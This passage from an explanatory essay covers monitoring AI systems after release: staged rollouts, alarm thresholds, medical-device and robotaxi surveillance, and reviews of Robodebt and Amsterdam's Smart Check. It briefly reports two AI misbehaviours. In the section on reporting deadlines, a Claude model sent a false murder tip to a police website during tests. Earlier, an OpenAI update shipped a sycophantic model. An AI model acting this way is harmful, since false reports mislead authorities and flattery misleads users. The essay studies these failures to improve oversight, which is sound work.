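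Using volunteers solves the problem of consent but introduces selection bias. People who sign up to try an unfinished chatbot are probably more enthusiastic about AI and perhaps less vulnerable than the average user. METR's second experiment had the opposite bias, because the keenest users of AI stayed away. The company can still randomly assign volunteers to the old or new version, which gives a fair comparison among volunteers but doesn't show how everyone else would respond.

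### Staged release as an experiment

Many companies release an update to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. This limits the damage if something goes wrong, but it is a good experiment only if the company chooses the early users at random and compares them with people still on the old version. If the company starts with paying customers or a single country, any difference may come from who those users are. Comparing the same users before and after the update can also be misleading, because a holiday or a news event can change what people ask.

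Each stage also has to last long enough for harm to appear. OpenAI's rollout took about two days, and the company spent the next two days watching for problems. By then everyone had the new version, so no control group remained. If OpenAI had paused at 10% of users for a week, most users would never have received the sycophantic model, and the company could have compared complaints from users with and without the new version.

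To detect harms that develop slowly, a company can keep a small random group on the old version for several months after everyone else has moved to the new one. A group of 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time would have been about five million people, easily enough to show the rise from 1.0 to 1.5 cases per 10,000. These users would go without any improvements in the new version, including safety fixes. The company might therefore have to give them urgent fixes, and the comparison would then no longer measure the effect of those fixes.

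Hospitals can run a similar comparison by introducing a system at one site after another in random order. The sites still waiting serve as the control group, and every site eventually gets the system. Staff at the later sites may hear about the system and change how they work before it arrives, which would make the system's effect look smaller than it is. After the last site switches over, any harm that takes longer to appear has to be found without a control group.

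## Monitoring after release

Once everyone has the new version, an organisation can only compare what happens with what it expected. Post-market surveillance repeats this comparison. The organisation counts how often people use the system, detects and confirms failures, and compares the failure rate with the expected rate. If the rate is too high, it investigates, and it restricts or withdraws the system if the cause is serious.

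### How many failures are too many

Suppose the bank's payment agent now makes 100,000 real payments a week. In a long pilot, staff checked every payment and found five serious errors per 100,000, so the bank expects about five a week. The actual number will vary by chance. If the errors are unrelated and the average is *m*, the chance of exactly *k* errors in a week is given by the Poisson formula:

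*m*^*k* × e^(−*m*) / *k*!

If errors average five a week, eleven or more will occur by chance in about 1.4% of weeks, or once every 17 months, so eleven is a reasonable threshold for an alarm.

If the agent's error rate doubles, the alarm has a 42% chance of going off each week. It takes 2.4 weeks on average to go off, and the agent makes about 12 extra serious errors in that time. Setting the alarm at nine errors a week would raise the weekly chance to 67%, but it would also cause a false alarm about every 15 weeks.

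An alarm is a reason to investigate, but the agent may be fine. Some of the errors may be customers' own mistakes. Or all eleven may come from one supplier that changed its account number, in which case they are related and the formula doesn't apply.

The comparison also fails if the bank doesn't know how many errors or payments there were:

| What happens | Average reported errors a week | Weeks with eleven or more |
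|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 5 | 1.4% |
| The error rate doubles | 10 | 42% |
| The error rate doubles, but people report only half the errors | 5 | 1.4% |
| The number of payments doubles, with the same error rate | 10 | 42% |

In the third case, under-reporting completely hides a doubling of the error rate. In the fourth, the bank gets frequent alarms about an agent that is working as well as ever. The bank can avoid those alarms by counting payments, which is easy to do from its own records. Under-reporting is harder to fix, because the bank has to look for errors that nobody has complained about. If staff recheck 5,000 random payments a week, they should find about 13 serious errors a year at the expected rate. That is enough to roughly estimate what share of errors people normally report, but the errors would turn up far too slowly for rechecking to replace the alarm.

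### Medical devices

Hospitals and regulators often lack both numbers. The FDA collects reports of injuries and malfunctions in its MAUDE database. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the database's reports on AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. Much of the information was missing, and the rest was often inaccurate, vague or misleading. The reports also omitted some of the main risks of AI, such as training data that does not represent the patients the model is used on.

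*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of AI devices cleared up to July 2023 had reports of harm or malfunction after release, and 5.8% were recalled. Both rates were lower than for other devices cleared by the same route. AI devices may be safer, but their failures may also be harder to notice. If software misses a cancer, the doctor may never suspect the software and so have no reason to report it.

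Companies could look for such failures themselves. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 scoping review by Muralidharan and colleagues, which found a prospective study for post-market surveillance in the documents of only 62 of 692 FDA-authorised AI devices (9.0%). A prospective study sets out in advance what data it will collect. Companies can still monitor the other 91% without such a study, or without mentioning it in their FDA documents. The review covers devices authorised up to 2023, and the FDA has authorised hundreds more since.

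In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the 9% more loosely, as devices with a surveillance "plan". They argue that hospitals check deployed models by hand, sporadically and often too late, and should instead use statistical tests with known error rates.

The first test looks for a change in the data. The patients may be older than before, or a disease may be more common, as flu is in winter. The link between symptoms and disease may also have changed, for example after a new medical guideline. Comparing patients' characteristics is quick because it doesn't require a confirmed diagnosis. But a model may work just as well on the new patients, so a second test checks its performance. If *M*₀ is the model's score before release, *M*₁ is its score now and *τ* is the largest acceptable drop, the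 test looks for convincing evidence that:

*M*₀ − *M*₁ > *τ*

The second test does require confirmed diagnoses, and a single hospital may not have many. Suppose X-ray software missed 10% of lung cancers at launch, and the hospital wants to know if that rate doubles to 20%. If it waits for 50 confirmed cancers and sets the alarm at ten misses, the chance of a false alarm is 2.5%, but the chance of detecting a doubling is only 56%. With 100 cancers and an alarm at sixteen misses, the chance of detection rises to 87% and the chance of a false alarm to 4%. The five NHS trusts in the LungIMPACT trial diagnosed 558 lung cancers in about a year and a half, so an average trust would take well over a year to reach 100.

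Dolin and colleagues suggest asking experts to label the most informative cases first, or using substitutes for a diagnosis, such as billing codes. Substitutes are faster but can become less accurate over time, so the hospital has to monitor them too. Hospitals also need to check groups of patients separately, because a good average can hide a decline in one group. These extra checks create more false alarms. A hospital with 50 independent alarms like the bank's would have about a 50% chance of at least one false alarm each week. Statistical methods can control this, but stricter alarms take longer to detect a real problem.

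### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals were using a tool from the medical records company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when researchers at the University of Michigan found that it performed much worse than Epic had reported. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked its predictions for 38,455 hospital stays. Its AUROC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 that guessing would give, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

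At the alert threshold the researchers used, the tool missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, although it would have sent alerts for 18% of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. The tool also added little to what doctors already knew, since it picked out just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics.

Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the tool before using it. In 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data first. The study had worked as surveillance, but slowly. It came out in June 2021 and covered hospital stays that had ended by October 2019. It also depended on one hospital having the data and the researchers to check a product that many others relied on.

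### Driverless cars

Car crashes are usually much easier to notice than missed diagnoses. Since 2021, a Standing General Order from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The order doesn't require them to report how many miles their cars drive, but the robotaxi company Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily.

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Compared with human drivers over the same distance, they had 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The published rates imply about 182 injury crashes, compared with 1,023 for human drivers, and 3 serious crashes, compared with 58. If we treat the human rates as exact, the 95% confidence intervals for the reductions are roughly 79% to 85% for injury crashes and 85% to 99% for serious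 ones.

The human crash rates are estimates that depend on several choices Waymo made. It started with police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out motorways. It then raised the injury figure because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

Waymo also gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense parts of a city. This makes a large difference in San Francisco, where Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, used whole urban areas without this weighting and got 1.27 for San Francisco and 1.33 for Phoenix. Differences in years and in the treatment of unreported crashes explain part of the gap,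 but not why San Francisco's rate is so much higher than Phoenix's only in Waymo's benchmark. Weighting by area is sensible, but Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco is less certain than the overall direction of the results.

Teoh and his colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes that a person might have reported to the police per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (confidence interval 60% to 75%).

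To get this result, the researchers read a description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They considered 308 of the 372 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars too minor to report. If they had counted all 372, the crash rate would have been about 7.4 per million miles, and Waymo's cars would have looked almost twice as dangerous as human drivers. The judgement seems fair, because the researchers counted doubtful cases against Waymo. Crash records also mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes they considered reportable and only 16% of the others. But Teoh and colleagues warn that nobody can keep reading every description as the number of cars grows.

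Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the reportable crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. This probably isn't the main reason for the low injury rate, since Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed. At the human rate in the IIHS study, Waymo would have had about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so having none is weak evidence that its rate is lower. Waymo says it still hasn't driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths, and too few miles is also why deaths are so hard to rule out before release.

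For other companies, even the basic comparison is impossible. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 41 reportable crashes involving driverless cars from Cruise, which has since closed its robotaxi service, but notes that nobody can calculate a crash rate for companies that don't publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the types of crashes that driverless cars and people have. This method covers every company that files reports, but it can't show whether any of them crashes more often than human drivers. Comparing years is also risky because NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reports in June 2025, so a fall in reports after that date may not mean fewer crashes.

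### What a crash rate misses

A low crash rate can hide dangerous behavior that has not yet hurt anyone. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because their software could drive past stopped school buses. Cameras on buses in Austin had recorded the violations, which would not have appeared in injury figures because nobody was hurt. Such recalls are usually software updates, so the cars can stay on the road.

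Investigators can also learn a lot from a single crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board is investigating one in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. One more injury barely changes a rate based on 271 million miles, but the investigation might find a fault that affects every Waymo car.

In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit and then dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Cruise stopped its driverless service that month. One crash was enough to show that the car could move with a person trapped underneath. The bank's alarm at eleven errors would be no use against a fault that let a thief empty any account. Monitoring therefore needs some triggers that depend on a rate and others that a single event can set off.

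### Reporting deadlines and the false police tip

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The high-risk rules apply to uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 December 2027, and to products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have been separately required to report serious incidents since August 2025.

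California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (the most advanced ones) to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large frontier developers to report within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

These deadlines start only when the company learns of the incident or decides that one has occurred, so they do little to prevent slow detection. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police system marked it as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended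 model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the wider problem of Claude taking unintended actions on real websites during the company's own tests and work. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but stopped giving models live internet access in internal evaluations.

A 72-hour deadline would have made little difference to a delay of two months. The state laws might not have covered the tip, since California's definition of a critical safety incident focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. A delay that does little harm in one case can do a lot of harm if the fault keeps recurring. If the bank took nine weeks to notice that its agent's error rate had doubled, the agent would make about 45 extra serious errors, compared with 12 under the weekly alarm.

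### Deciding in advance when to stop

People who have invested in a system may find reasons to explain away a bad week. Konrad and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand what will trigger a restriction or withdrawal, who will make the decision and how quickly they must act. The bank could adopt rules such as these:

- **Eleven or more serious errors in a week:** staff approve every payment above €500 until they have found the cause.
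- **A second such week within a month:** the head of payments withdraws the agent within one working day.
- **Any payment that gets past the invoice safeguard:** the agent stops immediately.

The numbers should depend on the harm and on what the bank would do without the agent. If staff make ten serious errors per 100,000 payments, withdrawing an agent that makes seven would increase serious errors. The bank also has to keep enough trained staff to take over, or it may be unable to withdraw the agent when its own rules require it. After a fix, the bank should treat the agent as a new version and watch it more closely for a while.

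### Learning from harm

Surveillance reveals problems after they have caused harm. This is usually tolerable for the payment agent because most mistakes come to light within days, and the bank can refund the customer, limit the size of payments and switch the agent off. Refusing to release the agent could also do harm if the existing process makes more errors.

Waymo uses a similar argument for driverless cars. It cites a modelling study by the research organisation RAND, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. But a crash can kill someone who never agreed to the risk. The argument also assumes that the cars are already safer when they are released, which monitoring after release can't establish. Waymo's good record supports its decision in hindsight, but it doesn't justify a similar release by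 a company with weaker evidence.

Learning from harm is much less acceptable when the first failure could be catastrophic or when switching the system off would not end the danger. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, waiting for attacks to measure the risk would be indefensible. If someone steals the model's weights, the developer can't withdraw the stolen copy. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* notes that theft, misuse by employees and harmful actions by AI agents can all happen before a model is released. It recommends testing for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, along with stronger security and internal monitoring.

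Surveillance also works poorly for harms that develop slowly, because millions of people may be using a system by the time the first cases appear. As with the warning signs in an A/B test, a company can gain some time by monitoring near misses, such as payments that a safeguard blocked or cars that braked just in time. But the company has to check that these near misses do precede the harm it fears, and it has no past cases to check against for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

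## Institutional review of decisions that affect people's rights

The bank can count its agent's errors because everyone agrees on what a wrong payment is. Decisions about benefits, jobs, credit or liberty are harder to score, because an accurate prediction can still lead to a decision that nobody had the right to make. Suppose a lender's model predicts repayment slightly better when it includes each applicant's sex. US law forbids lenders to use sex this way, so the lender has to use the less accurate model.

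Accuracy is also measured across a group of people. If 60 of every 100 defendants with a high risk score reoffend, the score is useful for planning how many probation officers to hire. But a judge sentencing one of those defendants can't tell from the score whether that defendant will reoffend. The defendant may also know something that would change the result, for example that a conviction on his record belongs to another man with the same name.

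Institutional review exists partly to give people a chance to contest decisions that affect their rights. Konrad and colleagues argue that a strong benchmark score cannot make up for the lack of a way to do this. This seems right, because the score is an average and the people who need to object are mostly those whose cases are exceptions.

### What a reviewer asks

Suppose a city wants a model to decide which tenants should lose rent support for failing to report income. A reviewer would probably start with legal authority. If the law lets officials stop payments only when they have evidence that a tenant earned too much, a high risk score isn't enough, however often high scores turn out to be right. The city also needs a lawful basis for combining the data. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?*, the Hague District Court struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch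 system for detecting welfare fraud, in 2020 because it violated the right to private and family life. The ruling did not depend on SyRI's error rate.

The factors in the model should be relevant to the legal question. For example, tenants who move often may be more likely in past data to have unreported income, but people also move often because they can't afford the rent, which is what the support is for. The reviewer would also compare how often the model wrongly flags tenants in different groups, and look for factors such as postcodes that can stand in for ethnicity.

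A tenant who loses her support needs reasons that she can answer. If the city writes that its records show wages from a café in March, she can reply that she left in February, but she can't answer a letter that says only that her risk score was 0.71. The official who reads her reply needs the time, information and authority to reach a different result. Officials who have to justify every disagreement with the model, but never an agreement, will probably not disagree often.

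She also needs someone outside the department to appeal to, and a remedy before she loses her home. If the appeal reveals a fault in the model, the city should look for everyone else who lost money because of that fault.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used only basic arithmetic, would have failed on almost all of these points. Australian benefits depend on how much a person earns each fortnight. From 2015, the government compared the income people had reported with tax records, looking for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. The tax records often gave only a yearly total, so the scheme divided that total evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

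Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses their job and claims benefits in the second half. Averaging divides the A$26,000 by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing.

Suppose, for example, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. (The real rules were more complicated.) The person was entitled to the full A$500, but an imaginary income of A$1,000 reduces the calculated entitlement to A$50. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights and bills the person A$5,850, although they owe nothing.

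The tax record and every step of the arithmetic in this example are correct. A proof or a test suite based on the scheme's own rules would not have revealed any fault in the program. Averaging works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the inquiry into the scheme, explains in The Conversation that many benefit recipients don't. Students are especially likely to have uneven earnings, because the academic year and the tax year don't match.

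Legally, a debt depended on what a person had actually earned while receiving the benefit, and an average is not evidence of that. The government still sent debt notices and left people to disprove them, which could mean finding payslips from years earlier. In November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that it had no lawful basis for her debt.

By then, the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government actually collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Class actions later brought the cost to the government to more than A$2.4 billion, as reported in SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The inquiry also heard from mothers whose children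 had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

That inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), heard 115 witnesses and made 57 recommendations. Its head, Catherine Holmes, called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). She also found it remarkable how little interest there had been in the scheme's legality.

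Officials had several chances to learn that averaging did not fit the legislation. Lawyers in the social services department advised this in 2014, before the scheme began. In 2018, an outside law firm reached a similar conclusion in draft advice, but the department never asked the firm to finalise it. The commission recommended that departments either finalise such advice within three months or record why they had not.

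Community Legal Centres Australia points out that members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals also rejected averaging in many cases. The government did not appeal these rulings, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients couldn't use them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended publishing significant decisions of this kind and drawing senior officials' attention to them. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, had investigated the scheme in 2017 but did not stop it. The commission wanted departments to have a legal duty to help with such investigations.

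Two more recommendations covered government automation in general. The first was that wherever the government automates decisions, people should have a clear way to seek review, a plain explanation of how the process works, and rules and algorithms that independent experts can examine. The second was that the government should consider giving some body the power to audit automated decisions. Progress has been slow, though iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Attorney-General is to lead work on regulation. In September 2026, the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would require government bodies to assess risks and explain automated decisions, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*.

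### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam took far more care with Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city began designing it in 2019, when a scandal over childcare benefits became public. The Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud and resigned over the scandal in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project using documents and data that the city disclosed.

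Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits. It sent applications that scored above a threshold to investigators and could not reject an application by itself. But investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications find no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

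To check for bias, the city had to decide what fair treatment meant. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the first version of the model on four possible measures:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
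| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share with nothing to investigate among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants fare worse on the last. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of pointless investigations evenly.

A model usually can't be fair by all four measures at once. Suppose that 20 of 100 applicants in one group have made serious errors, compared with 40 of 100 in another. A model that correctly flags half of these applicants and wrongly flags ten others in each group meets the city's standard. But half of the people it flags in the first group have made no serious errors, compared with a third in the second. It is also more likely to flag an applicant without serious errors in the second group (10 in 60) than in the first (10 in 80). Choosing between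 these measures is a political decision, and the error rates may reflect past investigators' prejudices.

Reducing one kind of bias in a model can increase another, as happened in Amsterdam. The first model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones. After the city changed the weight of different cases in the training data, this gap almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Lighthouse Reports goes a little too far in describing this trade-off as a mathematical certainty, because a better model can sometimes reduce several kinds of bias at once.

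The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, whereas the first model was more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch nationals.

The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, an advisory group of benefit recipients and their representatives, advised the city in March 2022 to stop. The council argued that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data in this way was disproportionate. It also objected to the use of age, among other variables. According to Openresearch.Amsterdam, the developers removed potentially discriminatory variables in response, but the city went ahead with a live pilot in 2023.

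In the pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 applications, the bias seemed to reverse. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The journalists found that it flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. According to Openresearch.Amsterdam, however, the model appeared to do better than the old method, and the bias analysis was inconclusive.

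The city was right to be unsure about the bias. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of all applicants, a 22% gap would mean that it wrongly flagged about 88 women and 72 men. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in five even if the model treated both sexes alike. The model probably flagged so many people because its threshold was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data merited investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people.

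In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. Some of the team had wanted another year to improve the model. His decision put the burden of proof on the city, whereas Robodebt had put it on the people receiving the notices. Putting it on the city is a sensible default when a system exposes people on low incomes to intrusive checks. But no pilot can prove that a model is free of bias. The city could have decided beforehand how large a gap between groups it would accept and how many cases it needed to rule out a larger one, as the Swedish breast-screening trial did with its 20% margin.

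Stopping also sent applicants back to the caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, described this as "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials. Their objection is a good one, but it supports reforming the old process more than keeping a model that had not clearly improved on it. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the council had always considered the old process discriminatory. The city promised a report on human bias and has postponed it several times.

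### The right to reasons

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an applicant who is denied credit is entitled to know the specific main reasons. The lender can't simply say that her score was too low. If it gives late payments as a reason, she can check her credit record and may find that the late payments belong to someone else.

Konrad and colleagues use these notices as evidence that people can contest decisions made with opaque models. A lender can calculate which factors lowered an applicant's score the most without fully understanding how the model works, but the applicant has to trust that calculation. Regulators can't tell from one applicant's reasons whether a lender refuses women more often than equally qualified men, so they need data on many applicants.

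Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally bans decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. If a decision is allowed because of a contract or consent, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

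A company might try to avoid the ban on automated decisions by dividing the work with another company. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated credit scores and argued that the banks using them made the decisions. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bank would have had a duty to explain the score without having the information to do so, while SCHUFA, which had that information, would have had no such duty.

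In February 2025, the Court ruled on explanations in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court ruled that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be. If a company says the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a regulator or court must see the information and decide how much to disclose.

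The US rule applies whether a person or a program refuses the credit. The EU restriction covers many more kinds of decision, but whether it applies depends on how much a human contributes. A bank could have an employee look at every score and then argue that the decision is not automated. The SCHUFA ruling makes that argument harder if the employee nearly always follows the score, but somebody has to find out whether the employee does.

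### Assessments before use and warnings in court

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using certain high-risk systems. The duty starts on 2 December 2027 and applies mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to set prices for life and health insurance. A private employer that uses AI to choose staff usually does not have to carry out the assessment, although the Act treats hiring as high-risk.

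The assessment must describe how and how often the organisation will use the system, who might suffer harm, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The organisation must send the results to a regulator, but it doesn't have to wait for approval. An outsider who obtains the assessment can check whether the organisation thought about a risk and hold it to its promises, but the assessment alone can't show that the safeguards work. Amsterdam completed several similar assessments for Smart Check, but the problems in the pilot still surprised the system's developers.

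American courts have relied on a weaker safeguard for risk scores in criminal sentencing. In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The court considered a COMPAS report that rated him high risk and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge the score properly because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret.

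In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records that went into his risk score, and that the judge would have given him the same sentence without it. But it barred judges from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required reports containing a score to include written warnings, for example that the company that makes the tool does not reveal how it weighs factors and that some studies have raised questions about bias against minority defendants.

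By checking the inputs, Loomis could have found any false conviction on his record, but not whether the tool gave unreasonable weight to a true one. The warnings give judges little help, because a judge can't correct for a possible bias without knowing how large it is. Under the Court of Justice's approach to trade secrets, a court examines the information and decides what to disclose. This seems fairer to the defendant, although the Court developed it in a case about a phone contract, not a prison sentence.

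### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. To reveal unequal treatment across many applicants, the auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75.

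US employment regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate. The New York law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool finds good employees, since a tool that picked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1.

Many employers have published no audit or notice. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether it is covered.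 An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, believes the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring the law.

This also makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that publishing them would be riskier than paying a fine. The fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or up to $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination case can cost much more.

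In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The auditors also made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the agency. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

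The agency agreed to adopt ten of the audit's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It also replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread violations, which offers little reassurance because it relied mainly on complaints to find them. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Timko and Schmidt work for a company that sells bias audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement, but the auditors' figures support their criticism.

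Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has more money, staff and technical skill, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a record of aggressive enforcement. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The city's oversight of its own AI still has a similar weakness, because some risk assessments are voluntary and the city relies on its agencies to report which tools they use, according to City & State (2026).

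The hiring law also lets employers choose and pay their auditors. It bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer, but one that often finds bias could still lose customers to a more lenient competitor. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors need licences and face inspections and lawsuits if they do poor work, while the New York law does not require bias auditors to have a licence. A regulator could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning auditors and collecting their fees from employers. The regulator would also have to give auditors access to the software, because employers often lease their tools and have no access to the data behind them.

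Publishing information can become a formality as well. Smart Check's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, still states that the model is better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate and treats almost all groups more equally. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, almost two years after it stopped the project because it couldn't rule out discrimination. The register shows that Smart Check is out of use, but doesn't explain why.

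### Human reviewers who defer to the machine

Many rules depend on a human to catch a system's mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. They often defer to automated advice, and when they overrule it, they may make the decision worse. Requiring oversight can then make a faulty system seem acceptable and shift the blame from the agency that bought it to the official who approved its output.

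Human review can still be useful. An official who phones an applicant may learn that an unexplained deposit was a loan from the applicant's sister, which no model could have worked out from the bank statement. Green objects to assuming that such checks work. He proposes requiring an agency to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that its form of oversight is effective, and then giving the public a chance to review and reject the plan.

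An agency could get some of this evidence by mixing 100 old cases, in which it knows the model was wrong, into its officials' normal work. If the officials correct only ten, their review catches about a tenth of such errors. How often they disagree with the model in ordinary cases is less informative, because officials who accept 98% of its recommendations may be deferring to it, or the model may be very good. Amsterdam trained its staff not to trust Smart Check too much and had several of them handle each flagged application. These precautions were reasonable, but a test like this would have shown whether they worked.

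### Appeals that few people use

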